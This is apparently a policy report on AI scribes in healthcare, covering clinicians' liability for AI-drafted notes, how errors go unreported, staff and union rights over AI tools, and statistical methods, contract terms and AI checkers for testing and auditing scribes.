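Doctors and hospitals also need to know whether their insurance covers AI errors. Browne Jacobson's *AI liability in healthcare* reports that most policies predate the current wave of AI and many don't mention it. Some insurers have started to include AI explicitly and others to exclude it. Clyde & Co advises insurers to review their wording for the same reason. A private clinic could ask its insurer to confirm in writing that it would still cover a negligence claim if an AI scribe had drafted the note, rather than risk discovering an exclusion after a patient sues.

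### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator who takes the blame when a largely automated system fails, despite having had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system and the organisations behind it.

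In *How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice*, Brand (2026) uses the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018, to raise the same problem. Brand asks whether the safety driver, Uber's engineers and managers, or the officials who allowed the tests were responsible. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The comparison fits AI scribes. The hospital chooses the product and the vendor decides how it works. The doctor can't change either, but signs the note. Lawyers and regulators then look first at the signature. A diagram in Lawton, Morgan and Porter (2024) shows a similar arrangement, in which the AI turns electronic data into a recommendation and the clinician makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the clinician is the obvious person to blame.

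It fits less well in other ways. An NHS trust normally pays the compensation, so the organisation that chose the scribe bears a financial cost. A doctor also has more control than a safety driver with seconds to react, because the doctor can correct the draft, or discard it and write the note by hand.

Some lawyers think the existing rules are fair. *AI in the NHS*, an article on medical negligence by the law firm JMW, argues that clinicians must use their own judgment to verify an AI tool's advice and that the law can already deal with new methods of treatment. It calls Medical Protection's fears and proposals "misplaced".

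There is a good case for holding the signing doctor liable. The doctor was in the room and said "amlodipine", whereas the vendor could not know which drug was right. Reading the medication line takes a few seconds. Doctors were also responsible for letters that secretaries typed from their dictation, and few people thought that unfair. If signing carried no liability, some doctors would check less, and patients would be less protected.

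Medical Protection's worry about the dilemma doctors face also applies less to scribes than to tools that recommend treatment. A doctor who rejects an AI diagnosis may later face the accusation that the AI was right. The taskforce suggests a radiologist could be negligent for not using an effective AI system. But a doctor who corrects a scribe's "atenolol" to "amlodipine" runs no such risk, and writing notes without a scribe is still normal practice.

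The case for holding the signer responsible is strong when the note lists the wrong drug and the doctor has just named the right one. It is weaker for an omission, especially if the doctor signs hours later and has no transcript. Only the vendor can make the AI scribe more accurate, and only the employer can give doctors more time to check its notes. The EU directive partly addresses this by making the vendor liable too, though a negligent doctor remains liable.

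The argument about being in the room doesn't apply to the colleague who prescribed from the note, or to a nurse who reads "atenolol" in an AI handoff summary. Either might reasonably be expected to notice the patient's asthma and question the drug. But if the patient had no asthma and atenolol was wrong for a reason discussed only in the consultation, neither could tell.

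## How staff report errors, and what say they have over the tools

The easiest way to handle a bad AI draft is to correct it and move on. This protects the patient, but the employer that bought the tool doesn't learn how often it is wrong. Inspectors who searched the incident reports of the US veterans' health system found no mention of AI. In England, patients have caught errors that their clinicians missed. A growing number of American nurses have contracts that give them a say over AI tools, but most of these contracts provide only for discussion, and very few let staff block a tool.

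### What happens to a bad draft

Suppose an AI scribe writes "atenolol" when the doctor said "amlodipine", and the doctor notices before signing. Correcting the word takes a few seconds. Telling the vendor takes longer, and filing a safety incident report takes longer still. If the incident form takes five minutes, that is about as much time as a scribe saves, on average, over five visits. The doctor may also not think of the error as an incident because it harmed nobody, although some reporting systems accept near misses.

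The hospital now has a correct note and no sign that anything went wrong. Comparing the stored draft with the signed version would show only that someone changed a drug name, not whether the scribe recorded the wrong drug or the doctor changed the prescription after the visit. UC Davis has an error rate only because researchers asked physicians to rate their drafts as well as correct them.

Clinicians often know a lot about their tool's mistakes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 45 of the 141 British GPs who used a scribe said that errors occurred often or always, and 20 reported errors with significant to critical implications. Users encountered errors most often in consultations that involved several people, complex histories or languages other than English. A hospital or practice would need to ask staff for this information before it could use it to decide where they should not rely on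 the scribe.

Reporting an error to the vendor is useful because only the vendor can change the model. But the buyer may never see the complaint unless the contract requires the vendor to share it. In Britain, device law doesn't require a vendor to report serious incidents to the regulator if its AI scribe isn't a medical device.

Among GPs using an AI scribe, 86% had chosen or been given Heidi Health's. Tim Cooper, a GP and Heidi's clinical director for the UK and Ireland, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, not regulation. Training might help doctors notice more errors, but their employers would not hear about them unless the training also covered reporting and reporting was quick.

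### No mention of AI in the veterans' incident reports

The best evidence on incident reporting comes from *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The review examined two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the department lets staff use with patients' information. Staff had shared 135 prompts for these tools on an internal site. The inspectors classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes.

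The veterans' health system shares its incident database with the military. The database receives about 180,000 reports a year and accepts near misses as well as errors that reached a patient. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

The tools probably caused some errors. The AI lead at the system's National Center for Patient Safety told the inspectors that a safety manager may categorise an incident by what happened to the patient, without identifying AI's part. If a nurse gave atenolol because of a wrong note, for example, the report might list only "wrong drug". Nobody could later trace the error to AI, because records written with AI carry no label. But the department could not measure how much staff used the chat tools for clinical work, so it is hard to guess how many AI errors the database should have contained.

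In 2025, the safety centre asked for an AI option in the database's list of causes, but the military agency that shares the system made no formal decision. VA OIG (2026) warned in January that the health system had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The department then planned an AI category and a campaign to teach staff to report AI errors, and aims to finish both by April 2027. The new category will help only when the person filing the report knows that AI wrote the text, and a ward nurse reading a finished note often won't know.

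Leaders of the department's AI work compared the chat tools to search engines. VA OIG rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which in practice meant the individual user. The department applies stricter safeguards to the AI scribe it is piloting, including testing before use and continued monitoring, so the inspectors' criticism of the chat tools doesn't fully apply to the scribe. However, their search found no reports about the scribe either.

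### Errors that patients found

Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, began looking into AI scribes after people told its local branches about errors in their records. Its report *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) combines a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026 with 44 accounts that patients sent in.

In one case, an AI scribe's summary stated that a patient had demyelination, damage to the covering of the nerves that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The result had read "null demyelination", according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. The patient, who worked in health care, noticed the error and queried it, and the hospital eventually corrected the record. She told Healthwatch that the experience was very traumatising and that staff called the error a typo. If the hospital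 also logged it as a typo, anyone counting AI errors there would miss it.

The Next Web describes three other errors from the watchdog's evidence. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one with a similar name. Another left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. A third recorded a doctor's advice to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

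These accounts show that some errors get past the clinician, but they come from 44 people who chose to write in, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Nor can the poll, which asked about attitudes, not errors. One patient reported that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Records also contained mistakes before scribes arrived. In an earlier Healthwatch survey, a quarter of adults had spotted errors in their NHS records, according to Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make records more or less accurate.

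The Guardian, which first reported the demyelination case, balanced it with an incorrect claim that more than half of 1,003 GPs surveyed thought their AI records were more accurate than their own. In the study, 55% of the 141 GPs who used a scribe rated the notes as better, which could mean fuller or tidier.

Patients are a useful extra check because they know what they said and have a strong interest in the result. But they have to see the note, understand it and know that a scribe wrote it. The woman with the false diagnosis was a health professional, and many patients would have believed the summary. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used. Most of their clinicians may not have used one, but some patients told Healthwatch England that they had found out only afterwards.

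In the poll, 69% of the public said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the text for accuracy. Respondents were almost evenly split on the NHS rollout, with 38% in favour and 37% against, though strong opponents (21%) outnumbered strong supporters (11%). Healthwatch England recommends that services tell patients whom to contact about errors, and that regulators set out how staff must check summaries and which body handles problems.

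### The English safety investigator

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to NHS patients independently of hospitals, announced an inquiry into AI scribes on 6 August 2026. According to HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, adoption is accelerating while the effects on safety are not fully understood. HSSIB also found signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents are too undeveloped to give confidence that anyone is identifying new risks.

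The inquiry will examine how scribes have harmed or could harm patients and who is accountable for their safety. HSSIB expects to publish its report in summer 2027. The inquiry focuses on hospital care for acutely ill adults, so its findings may apply less to the work of GPs and mental health staff.

HSSIB had already found similar weaknesses in an older technology, the software that hospitals use to prescribe drugs and record when patients receive them. Its May 2026 report, *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks*, explains that the health system does not consistently identify or share safety lessons about this software. Staff often rely on informal networks, so a lesson may not reach other hospitals or the people who design and buy the products. Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* adds that formal reporting routes did not reliably capture these lessons.

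AI scribes will probably be harder to monitor than prescribing systems. If a prescribing system's menu offers the wrong dose, it will offer it again tomorrow, so an investigator can reproduce the fault. A scribe that gets a drug wrong may get it right the next time, and the recording may be gone. The Next Web also counted 27 different scribes in use in England, which leaves less evidence about each one. If ten hospitals each see one false diagnosis from the same product, each may put it down to chance unless someone combines their reports.

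### Information, consultation or a veto

Staff who can't get errors counted may still be able to influence which tool they use. Their rights vary a great deal:

| Arrangement | What staff get | Can they stop a tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians on purchasing committees | consultation | only if the committee makes the decision |
| Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions | information and joint recommendations | no |
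| NewYork-Presbyterian nurses | discussion if AI cuts staffing | no |
| University of California nurses | a role in selecting and validating technology | no veto announced |
| Mission Hospital nurses, North Carolina | union approval before use, according to the union | yes |
| German works councils | information, plus agreement on tools that can monitor staff | they can hold it up |
| EU AI Act | information about high-risk AI | no |

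Clinicians had a say when the Cleveland Clinic introduced its AI scribe. Nurses are less likely to have one. Maxim Topaz, a nurse and professor at Columbia University, told Interlochen Public Radio that managers and procurement staff often choose a technology and hand it down to the nurses (*As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital*, 2026). Topaz says the tools have to be vetted and validated, and that "we need to know what the error rates are".

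The most detailed account of a negotiation over AI is *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) by Kochan, Kelly and Minster, who observed talks between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance. The Alliance represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees. Before the talks, Kochan had presented both sides with a plan for involving workers, and both could comment on a draft of the study, so the account is well informed but not detached.

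Union representatives wanted workers involved from "inception", the point where someone defines the problem a tool should solve. Managers sometimes said the earliest realistic stage was the start of implementation planning, by which time Kaiser would normally have chosen the product. Workers described cases where Kaiser bought a tool before consulting them, and others where it consulted them but did not use their input. They also asked for an inventory of the AI already in use. Managers replied that this might not be feasible. Kochan and colleagues suggest this is partly because separate parts of Kaiser make their own purchases.

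The resulting agreement sets up a task force of five union and five management members to share information about planned tools and make recommendations. It covers tools that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets, though either side can propose other large projects. Kaiser's roughly 3,500 local teams of staff and managers can also suggest uses for AI. The statement of values calls for employee input throughout a tool's life, but Kochan and colleagues conclude that it creates no clear, enforceable rules. A nurse could ask for an AI scribe's error rate through the task force, but could not make Kaiser provide it.

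In February 2026, more than 4,000 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian reached a deal that their union said included its first safeguards on AI, according to Fortune (2026). They ratified it (WABC, *Last of NYC's striking nurses to head back to work*, 2026) after a 41-day strike. World Socialist Web Site (2026), which strongly opposed the deal, quotes the clause as saying that if AI directly reduces staffing, the two sides "will meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts". The quoted clause provides for consultation about jobs and would not help a nurse who thinks a handoff summary is unreliable.

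The University of California's contract with more than 25,000 nurses goes further on choosing tools. It gives nurses a central role in "selecting, designing, and validating new technology" (Daily Bruin, 2025) and runs until January 2030 (Becker's Hospital Review, *25,000 U of California nurses ratify 4-year contract*). The right to help with validation matters most here, because nurses could ask for a test on their own cases and see the results. Other contracts give nurses a say in implementing AI, which may happen after the purchase. Examples are the contracts at 17 HCA hospitals in six states (Becker's Hospital Review, *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA*) and at Sutter Davis in California (National Nurses United, *Davis nurses approve first contract*).

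Nurses at Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, have the closest thing to a veto over AI tools. National Nurses United says the hospital's 2024 contract bars AI without the union's approval, according to Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*. The hospital did not comment, and the article gives no example of the union refusing a tool.

Nurses at Munson Hospital in Michigan reached a tentative deal with the hospital in June 2026, when it had not bought AI note-taking software for nurses. The union said the deal included guardrails on AI. Agreeing on testing before a purchase is easier than reopening a signed contract with a vendor. Jenn Standfest, Munson's chief nursing officer, sees benefits in AI that reduces administrative work, because that work contributes to burnout.

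**German works councils.** Kochan and colleagues describe works councils as elected bodies that employers must consult before introducing new technology. If a tool can monitor staff, German law also requires the council's agreement, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides can't agree. A hospital AI scribe that logs each clinician's use would probably need this agreement. The council can also call in an expert to assess AI at the employer's expense, which could give staff a rare independent check on a vendor's claims.

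The right is less useful against bad notes because it depends on whether a tool monitors staff, not on whether its notes are accurate. In 2024, a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the employer could not see how they used it. Many German hospitals also fall outside this law, because public hospitals have staff councils under separate laws and church-run hospitals have their own system.

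The EU AI Act requires an employer to tell affected workers and their representatives that they will be subject to a high-risk AI system before using it at work. It doesn't require the employer to ask their opinion or give them an error rate. An AI scribe that only writes notes will usually fall outside the high-risk category, unless it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. It could also become high-risk if a hospital used it to evaluate staff, for instance by scoring how doctors speak to patients. The duty does not yet apply to AI medical devices.

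### Declining to use the tool

Some staff can decline to use an AI tool, as some clinicians at Vanderbilt and Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker at Kaiser, did. Hannah Drummond, a nurse and union representative at Mission Hospital, told Healthcare Brew that it is possible to opt out of the AI in Epic's health record.

Declining an AI scribe has drawbacks even where the employer permits it. The clinician loses any time it would save, and may not be able to return to a human scribe if the hospital has cut those contracts. If managers start to expect faster notes from everyone, clinicians who write theirs without the scribe will look slow. According to Marcucci-Morris, clinicians at Kaiser can already face pressure to use the scribe when their notes are late.

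Other workers have no real choice. A medical coder can turn off a tool that suggests codes but still has to work from notes written by someone else's AI scribe, and a ward nurse can't avoid an AI handoff summary if there is no other handoff. Healthcare Brew reports that in a 2024 survey of 2,300 National Nurses United members, 29% said they could not override AI with their own clinical judgment. This is weak evidence of how many nurses can reject a draft, because the union surveyed its own members and the figure isn't specific to tools that draft text.

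The right to override AI was also contentious at Kaiser. Managers pointed out that licensed clinicians are already legally responsible for their decisions and can therefore reject what AI recommends. Union members asked about unlicensed staff, whose experience might also lead them to disagree with it. The final text refers to "human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate". This wording supports a worker who corrects a draft but doesn't give anyone the right to work without the tool.

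Hospitals have their own reasons to keep that option open. Patients can refuse an AI scribe, and Healthwatch England wants clinicians to switch it off when patients ask during sensitive conversations. When Hurricane Helene cut the power in 2024, staff at Mission Hospital had to write their charts on paper for several days. A clinician who has stopped writing notes unaided will find both situations harder.

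### Why managers prefer one product

Managers have good reasons not to let everyone choose their own scribe. Each product needs a contract, a link to the health record, training and, in England, a separate safety case. NHS England states that its guidance isn't meant for individuals who want to use tools without their organisation's supervision. Mills & Reeve note that its supplier registry is meant to help the NHS adopt products more consistently. An employee's own app may also send patients' information to a company that the employer has never checked.

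A single product also makes errors easier to count. Staff can learn its typical errors, and a hospital can combine reports from every department. But its weaknesses then affect everyone. If the chosen scribe tends to leave out diagnoses or works badly with interpreters, the clinics most affected can't switch to a better one.

Managers at Kaiser most often argued that slow decisions could hurt patient care and leave Kaiser behind its competitors. They also worried about confidential negotiations with vendors, the technical knowledge needed to compare products, and whether busy union representatives could respond in time. One manager feared that a promise to involve workers from "inception" would lead to grievances, because ideas and pilots start in many places and nobody can say exactly when a project begins.

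These are fair objections to asking every worker about every purchase, but they don't justify withholding test results. A hospital could choose one AI scribe, keep the price confidential and still show staff how often its drafts were wrong.

### Whether staff involvement changes the tools

Union representatives at Kaiser argued that involving workers early saves time because they spot design flaws before a rollout. This is plausible, and some managers accepted that moving too quickly can lead to expensive rework. But Kochan and colleagues do not measure the effect or describe any AI tool that Kaiser changed or rejected under the agreement. The agreement only became part of the local contracts in March 2026, and the task force had not yet launched when the study came out in July.

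The evidence from earlier technology is a little more encouraging. When Kaiser introduced electronic health records, union members trained as "peer advisors" became a trusted source of help for colleagues who struggled with the new system. Kochan and colleagues also cite work on AI at Duke Health that recommends working with vendors to adjust tools in response to users' feedback. Both examples suggest that involving staff helps them use a tool, but neither shows that it makes the tool more accurate or changes which one a hospital buys.

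Most of the examples involving note-drafting tools don't show what came of staff feedback. It isn't yet known whether Epic will change its chart summaries in response to comments from the nurses at UCLA Health, and the published account of the Cleveland Clinic's pilot doesn't show how much clinicians' opinions counted. To find out, a hospital would have to record what staff reported during a trial and what the vendor or buyer did about each problem.

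## How to test a tool before purchase and monitor it afterwards

A buyer needs several hundred notes from consultations like its own, and reviewers to compare them with recordings, to get an error rate it can trust. This takes weeks of clinicians' time, which a region or a large hospital can spare but a small practice can't. The buyer also has to find out how many errors its own staff catch, because a test of the scribe doesn't measure that. Transcript links and AI checkers can help reviewers find false statements, but they are much less useful for finding omissions.

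### Consultations like the buyer's own

Staged consultations let a buyer test every product on the same material, knowing what each note should contain. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* tested seven scribes on the same recordings of actors playing the clinician and the patient in eight scenarios, including diarrhoea, a panic attack and memory loss. The researchers compared each summary with a transcript that a person had checked. These consultations averaged only seven minutes, and real ones are often longer and more confused, so a buyer should add some real visits, recorded with the patients' consent.

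The recordings should include the conditions that staff find difficult. The Veterans Health Administration's test included noise, accents and a consultation where the speakers wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician.

Hospitals that use interpreters should also test AI scribes on interpreted visits, because testing only English visits won't show whether a scribe copies an interpreter's mistakes into the note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested this by adding interpreters' mistakes to simulated visits with Spanish-speaking patients. More than half of the mistakes appeared in the notes from two vendors' scribes, and mistakes in translating the patient's words were more likely to appear than mistakes in translating the clinician's.

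Results from one department may not apply to another. Fox and colleagues cite an Oxford evaluation of four scribes in acute hospital services, in which accuracy varied with the clinical workflow but not with the product. A hospital that wants a scribe for its emergency department should test it on emergency visits, even if the outpatient clinics already use it.

The buyer should generate the notes itself, using the template and settings that staff will use. If the vendor generates them unobserved, as in Ontario, it can submit the best of several attempts. Running some recordings through the scribe two or three times would also show how much its notes vary. The buyer should keep the recordings secret, because a vendor that had them could tune its product to them. Scribes that listen to audio work in real time, so 456 ten-minute consultations require 76 hours of playback, which can be split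 across several devices.

### A written standard for errors

Reviewers need written definitions before they start, because the error rate can vary severalfold depending on the standard they use. UC Davis Health used four short questions. Taylor and colleagues, for example, defined an omission as information the physician would have included if they had written the note without AI. Entering each rating took a median of 38 seconds, not counting the time to read the note.

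Severity ratings also need a written scale. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same facts without a written scale, the models agreed barely more than chance would predict (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.66 with a written scale, though part of the improvement may have come from using a different pair of models.

An average quality score is a poor substitute for counting errors. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a Canadian comparison, rated notes from 1 to 3 on seven qualities, including accuracy, organisation and conciseness, and averaged the results. A note with the lowest mark for accuracy and full marks for everything else would score 2.7 out of 3. In a hospital trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes scored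 higher overall than clinicians' notes, 37.1 against 34.6 out of 40, even though they scored slightly lower for accuracy, mainly because they were more thorough and better organised.

Reviewers should not know which product wrote a note, or whether a person did. In the Veterans test, three clinicians wrote notes for each visit and six raters scored every note blind. Including human notes is worth the extra work because buyers can tell whether the scribe is better or worse than their current notes only by scoring both by the same standard.

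Software can flag possible errors for reviewers to confirm, but reviewers may agree with its flags too readily, as the clinicians who checked samples for Fox and colleagues may have done. A buyer could test for this by mixing in some false flags, and could also have reviewers read some of the notes without any flags.

### How many notes to check

Suppose a scribe produces *n* notes and reviewers find no serious error in any of them. The highest error rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is:

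highest compatible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Notes without a serious error | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Ontario tested each scribe on two recordings, so even two flawless notes would have been very little evidence that a scribe was accurate. The hospital trial with the higher AI scores compared only 18 pairs of notes, because practical constraints limited data collection before the scribe's scheduled start. Even if none of the 18 AI notes had contained a serious error, the true share of notes with serious errors could still have been 15%.

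A test that allows no errors can also reject good products. A scribe with a true serious-error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of producing 299 clean notes in a row (0.995^299). A buyer could allow one serious error, but would then need about 473 notes to show that the rate is below 1%.

Present scribes seem unlikely to pass either test, since physicians at UC Davis found potentially serious errors in 5.3% of the drafts they rated. It is more realistic to estimate the rate and decide whether it is acceptable. The number of notes required depends on the expected rate *p* and the margin of error:

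notes needed = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ margin²

Estimating a 5% rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 456 notes (1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02²). Estimating a 30% rate to within 5 points takes about 323.

These formulas assume that the notes are independent. Notes from one clinician tend to resemble each other, because the same person has the same accent, speaks at the same speed and sees similar patients. Statisticians adjust for this as follows:

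effective number of notes = notes ÷ (1 + (notes per clinician − 1) × correlation)

It is better to collect a few notes from many clinicians than many notes from a few, because notes from the same clinician tend to be similar. For example, if 20 clinicians supply 456 notes, and the correlation between notes from the same clinician is a hypothetical 0.05, those notes provide only about as much information as 218 independent ones.

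Comparing products requires even larger samples. A buyer needs about 290 notes from each of two scribes to have an 80% chance of detecting that one makes errors in 30% of notes and the other in 20%. Using the same consultations for both should reduce that number. Fox and colleagues warn that a sample of 115 notes, like the one they reviewed a second time, is too small to distinguish two products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points. Their estimate from that sample was 27.8%, with a confidence interval from 20.5% to 36.6%.

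Comparing subgroups takes the most work. Detecting a difference between serious errors in 5% of one patient group's notes and 10% of another's takes about 430 notes from each group. Few hospitals could do this for every accent, language and specialty. A hospital could start with the groups it most expects the scribe to serve badly, and check smaller samples from the others for obvious failures.

The buyer should set the pass mark before it sees any results. For example, it could reject any scribe unless the whole confidence interval for its rate of serious errors lies below 8%. A scribe with a 5% rate in 456 notes would pass, because its interval runs up to about 7%. The same rate in only 100 notes would fail, because the true rate could be above 9%. The buyer should reject a scribe that misses the mark, even if it has a low price or a pleasant interface.

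### Testing the people who check

A scribe with serious errors in 5% of its drafts is much safer if staff catch nine in ten of those errors than if they catch one in three. To measure the share they catch, a hospital can keep the recording, the draft and the signed note for a random sample of visits and have reviewers count how many of the draft's errors the clinician corrected. This doesn't require planting errors in the drafts.

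This method measures what clinicians do during ordinary work, with their usual workload and delays. But serious errors are fairly rare, so its estimates are imprecise. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, a sample of 456 includes about 24 such drafts, and if clinicians caught half of them, the true catch rate could be from about 30% to 70%. The reviewers must also work quickly, because each missed error they find is in a real patient's record and needs to be corrected.

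Planting errors in a test setting gives more data. About 96 planted errors are enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within 10 points, again assuming independence. If one draft in four contains an error, 20 clinicians could cover them by checking about 19 drafts each, much as physicians did in Biro's experiment with patient messages. But errors that common may keep people unusually alert. Putting an error in only one draft in 20 would be closer to real work but would take 1,920 drafts.

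Clinicians who check an AI scribe's note normally remember the consultation, so a realistic test should have them hold one first. They could see actors playing patients in the morning, do other work, then check the drafts in the afternoon. A test for nurses who receive AI handoff summaries should instead give them a summary, the patient's chart and no more time than a normal shift allows. Fox and colleagues say "the obvious next step" is to study which errors clinicians catch when they sign notes at a realistic speed.

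It is surprisingly hard to make notes with deliberate omissions to test whether clinicians notice what is missing. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. If a hospital just deletes one line about an allergy, it may mark a clinician down for missing the omission when the note still mentions the allergy elsewhere.

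Testers should never plant errors in live records, even though people behave most naturally when they don't know about a test. A colleague could act on a false drug entry or diagnosis before anyone removed it, and the software might already have copied it into a letter.

Even in a test setting, staff should agree to take part knowing that the drafts may contain errors, and they should learn afterwards what they missed. Managers should see only group results. If they could discipline staff over individual scores, staff would have good reason to refuse to take part or to check the drafts far more carefully than they can at work. A low score may also be due more to having only ten minutes between appointments than to the person's ability.

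### Audits after purchase

An acceptance test measures how well the scribe performs on the day of the test. Afterwards, the vendor may change the language model, the hospital may change its template, and clinicians may check the drafts less as they get used to them. NHS England advises buyers to keep auditing clinical documentation and to compare the performance they observe with what the supplier reports.

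A hospital could audit 50 randomly chosen notes a month, but one month's results would be very noisy. Suppose the normal rate of serious errors is 5% and the hospital investigates whenever it finds six or more in a month. It would raise a false alarm in about 4% of months. If the true rate doubled to 10%, the audit would have only a 38% chance of detecting the change in any one month, and about a 77% chance within three months. A larger sample just after an update would find a problem sooner.

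The software should randomly select the notes for clinicians to rate, since clinicians may forget or pick easy ones. UC Davis asked each physician to rate 20 drafts and reminded them regularly, but the median physician rated 11.

Auditors also need recordings, which conflicts with the usual advice to delete them. According to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes*, NHS England advises that organisations should normally delete audio and transcripts once they have a verified summary, unless they have a clear reason to keep them, such as monitoring the tool's performance. A hospital could keep a small random sample for a few weeks, tell patients about it and delete everything else on the normal schedule. For psychotherapy, recordings of staged sessions may be better than recordings of real ones.

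Edit logs are a useful supplement because they cost almost nothing to collect. They show whether more notes are going unedited, and they can also reveal a sudden rise in heavily edited notes, which may mean the scribe has got worse. UC Davis is studying how well the vendor's edit figures match physicians' own ratings. Until hospitals know that, they should use the logs to decide where to audit, not to measure accuracy.

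AI can make audits cheaper. The review by Fox and colleagues cost about $530 in model fees for 565 notes, or less than a dollar each. They sent every full transcript and note to two AI companies, so a hospital that did this with real visits would need data-protection agreements with both. Removing names would help, but the hospital should replace each one with the same substitute in the transcript and the note, because blanking names out would hide any that the scribe invented. Fox and colleagues ran their review only once, so they don't know how much a second run would differ. An auditor who sees a small change from one quarter to the next therefore can't tell whether the scribe or the AI reviewer caused it.

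### What to put in the contract

Much of this monitoring is impossible unless the vendor cooperates, and a buyer has the most leverage before it signs. Buyers could turn the advice on audit rights in the July 2026 letter from NHS England and the medical devices regulator into specific terms:

| Contract term | Why the buyer needs it |
|---|---|
| A version number on every note, and notice before the model changes | Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of three products |
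| The right to repeat the acceptance test after an update, and to leave without penalty if the scribe fails | an update can bring new errors |
| Access to drafts, signed notes and edit logs | UC Davis got edit figures for individual notes for only 960 of 7,545 drafts, because of technical problems |
| Recordings of a random sample, kept until the audit is finished | auditors can't reliably find omissions without them |
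| Permission to share test results with staff and other buyers | vendors' terms may restrict what a tester can publish |

The version number is particularly important. Fox and colleagues collected some notes in June 2026 and the rest in August. They could date the notes but had no version numbers, so they can't say whether any of the products changed in between. A hospital that saw more wrong drugs in August than in June would have the same problem if it hadn't recorded version numbers.

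A vendor that updates its model often can reasonably refuse to wait for every customer to test and approve each update, especially one that fixes a dangerous fault. But frequent updates are a weak reason not to tell customers that the model has changed. A hospital could keep a set of staged recordings and run them through each new version within a few days. This would reveal a serious new problem, even if the sample was too small to measure a slight one.

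### Links to the transcript

An AI scribe can link each sentence in the draft to the part of the transcript it came from, which should make false statements much easier to check. If the note of a telephone call records an examination, the linked transcript would not support it. A doctor whose note wrongly says "thumb spica applied" could click on the sentence and read where they changed their mind about applying it.

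A link from the note to the transcript is less useful when the speech recognition made the mistake. If the doctor said "amlodipine" and the software transcribed it as "atenolol", the transcript will appear to confirm the wrong drug, and only the audio will show the error.

Links do little to help clinicians notice omissions, because a missing allergy has no sentence in the draft to click on. A vendor could also highlight the parts of the transcript that the draft didn't use. But a good note leaves out most of what people say, so clinicians would have to search through greetings, repetition and small talk for anything important. Vendors could test whether either feature helps clinicians catch a larger share of errors by giving the same flawed drafts to clinicians with and without it.

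### AI checkers

Another AI model can check the draft note against the transcript for errors. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of such a checker on pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. They rated each version on how reliably it gave the flawed note a lower score than the correct one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The ratings ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

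Fox and colleagues give an explanation much like the one for transcript links. A model can compare a false sentence with the transcript, but a missing fact leaves no text to examine. Simple changes to the instructions helped only a little. One checker, which Composo uses in its own evaluations, had been told that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line didn't help. Telling the checker to report omissions raised its detection rate from 13.1% (with the line deleted) to 25.6%, but it also flagged 12.1% of the complete notes.

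The two methods that began by listing the facts in the transcript did better. One detected 24.6% of the notes with an omission, cost $0.45 a note and named the missing fact. The other detected 36.9%, cost about $0.05 a note and gave only a score. For a clinician with 20 notes a day, that is $9 or about $1 a day. The more expensive method is probably worth more to a busy clinician, who can check one named fact in seconds but would have to reread the whole note to act on a score.

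The expensive method flagged 45 of a commercial scribe's drafts that had a confirmed omission, and it identified the right omission in 34 of them. It was poor at detecting added or altered content, so a hospital would need a second checker for that.

These results support using AI checkers as an extra safeguard if the hospital first tunes them on its own notes to limit false alarms. They don't justify reducing human review, because even the better method missed nearly two-thirds of the notes that had an omission. The hospital should also test the checker itself and measure whether clinicians catch more errors with it or leave the checking to the software.

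### Requiring clinicians to confirm that they checked

The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario (2026) recommended that AI scribes make users confirm they have reviewed each note. This would create a clear record of who is responsible for the note and might remind a hurried doctor to read the draft. People seem to defer less to AI when they feel accountable for their decisions.

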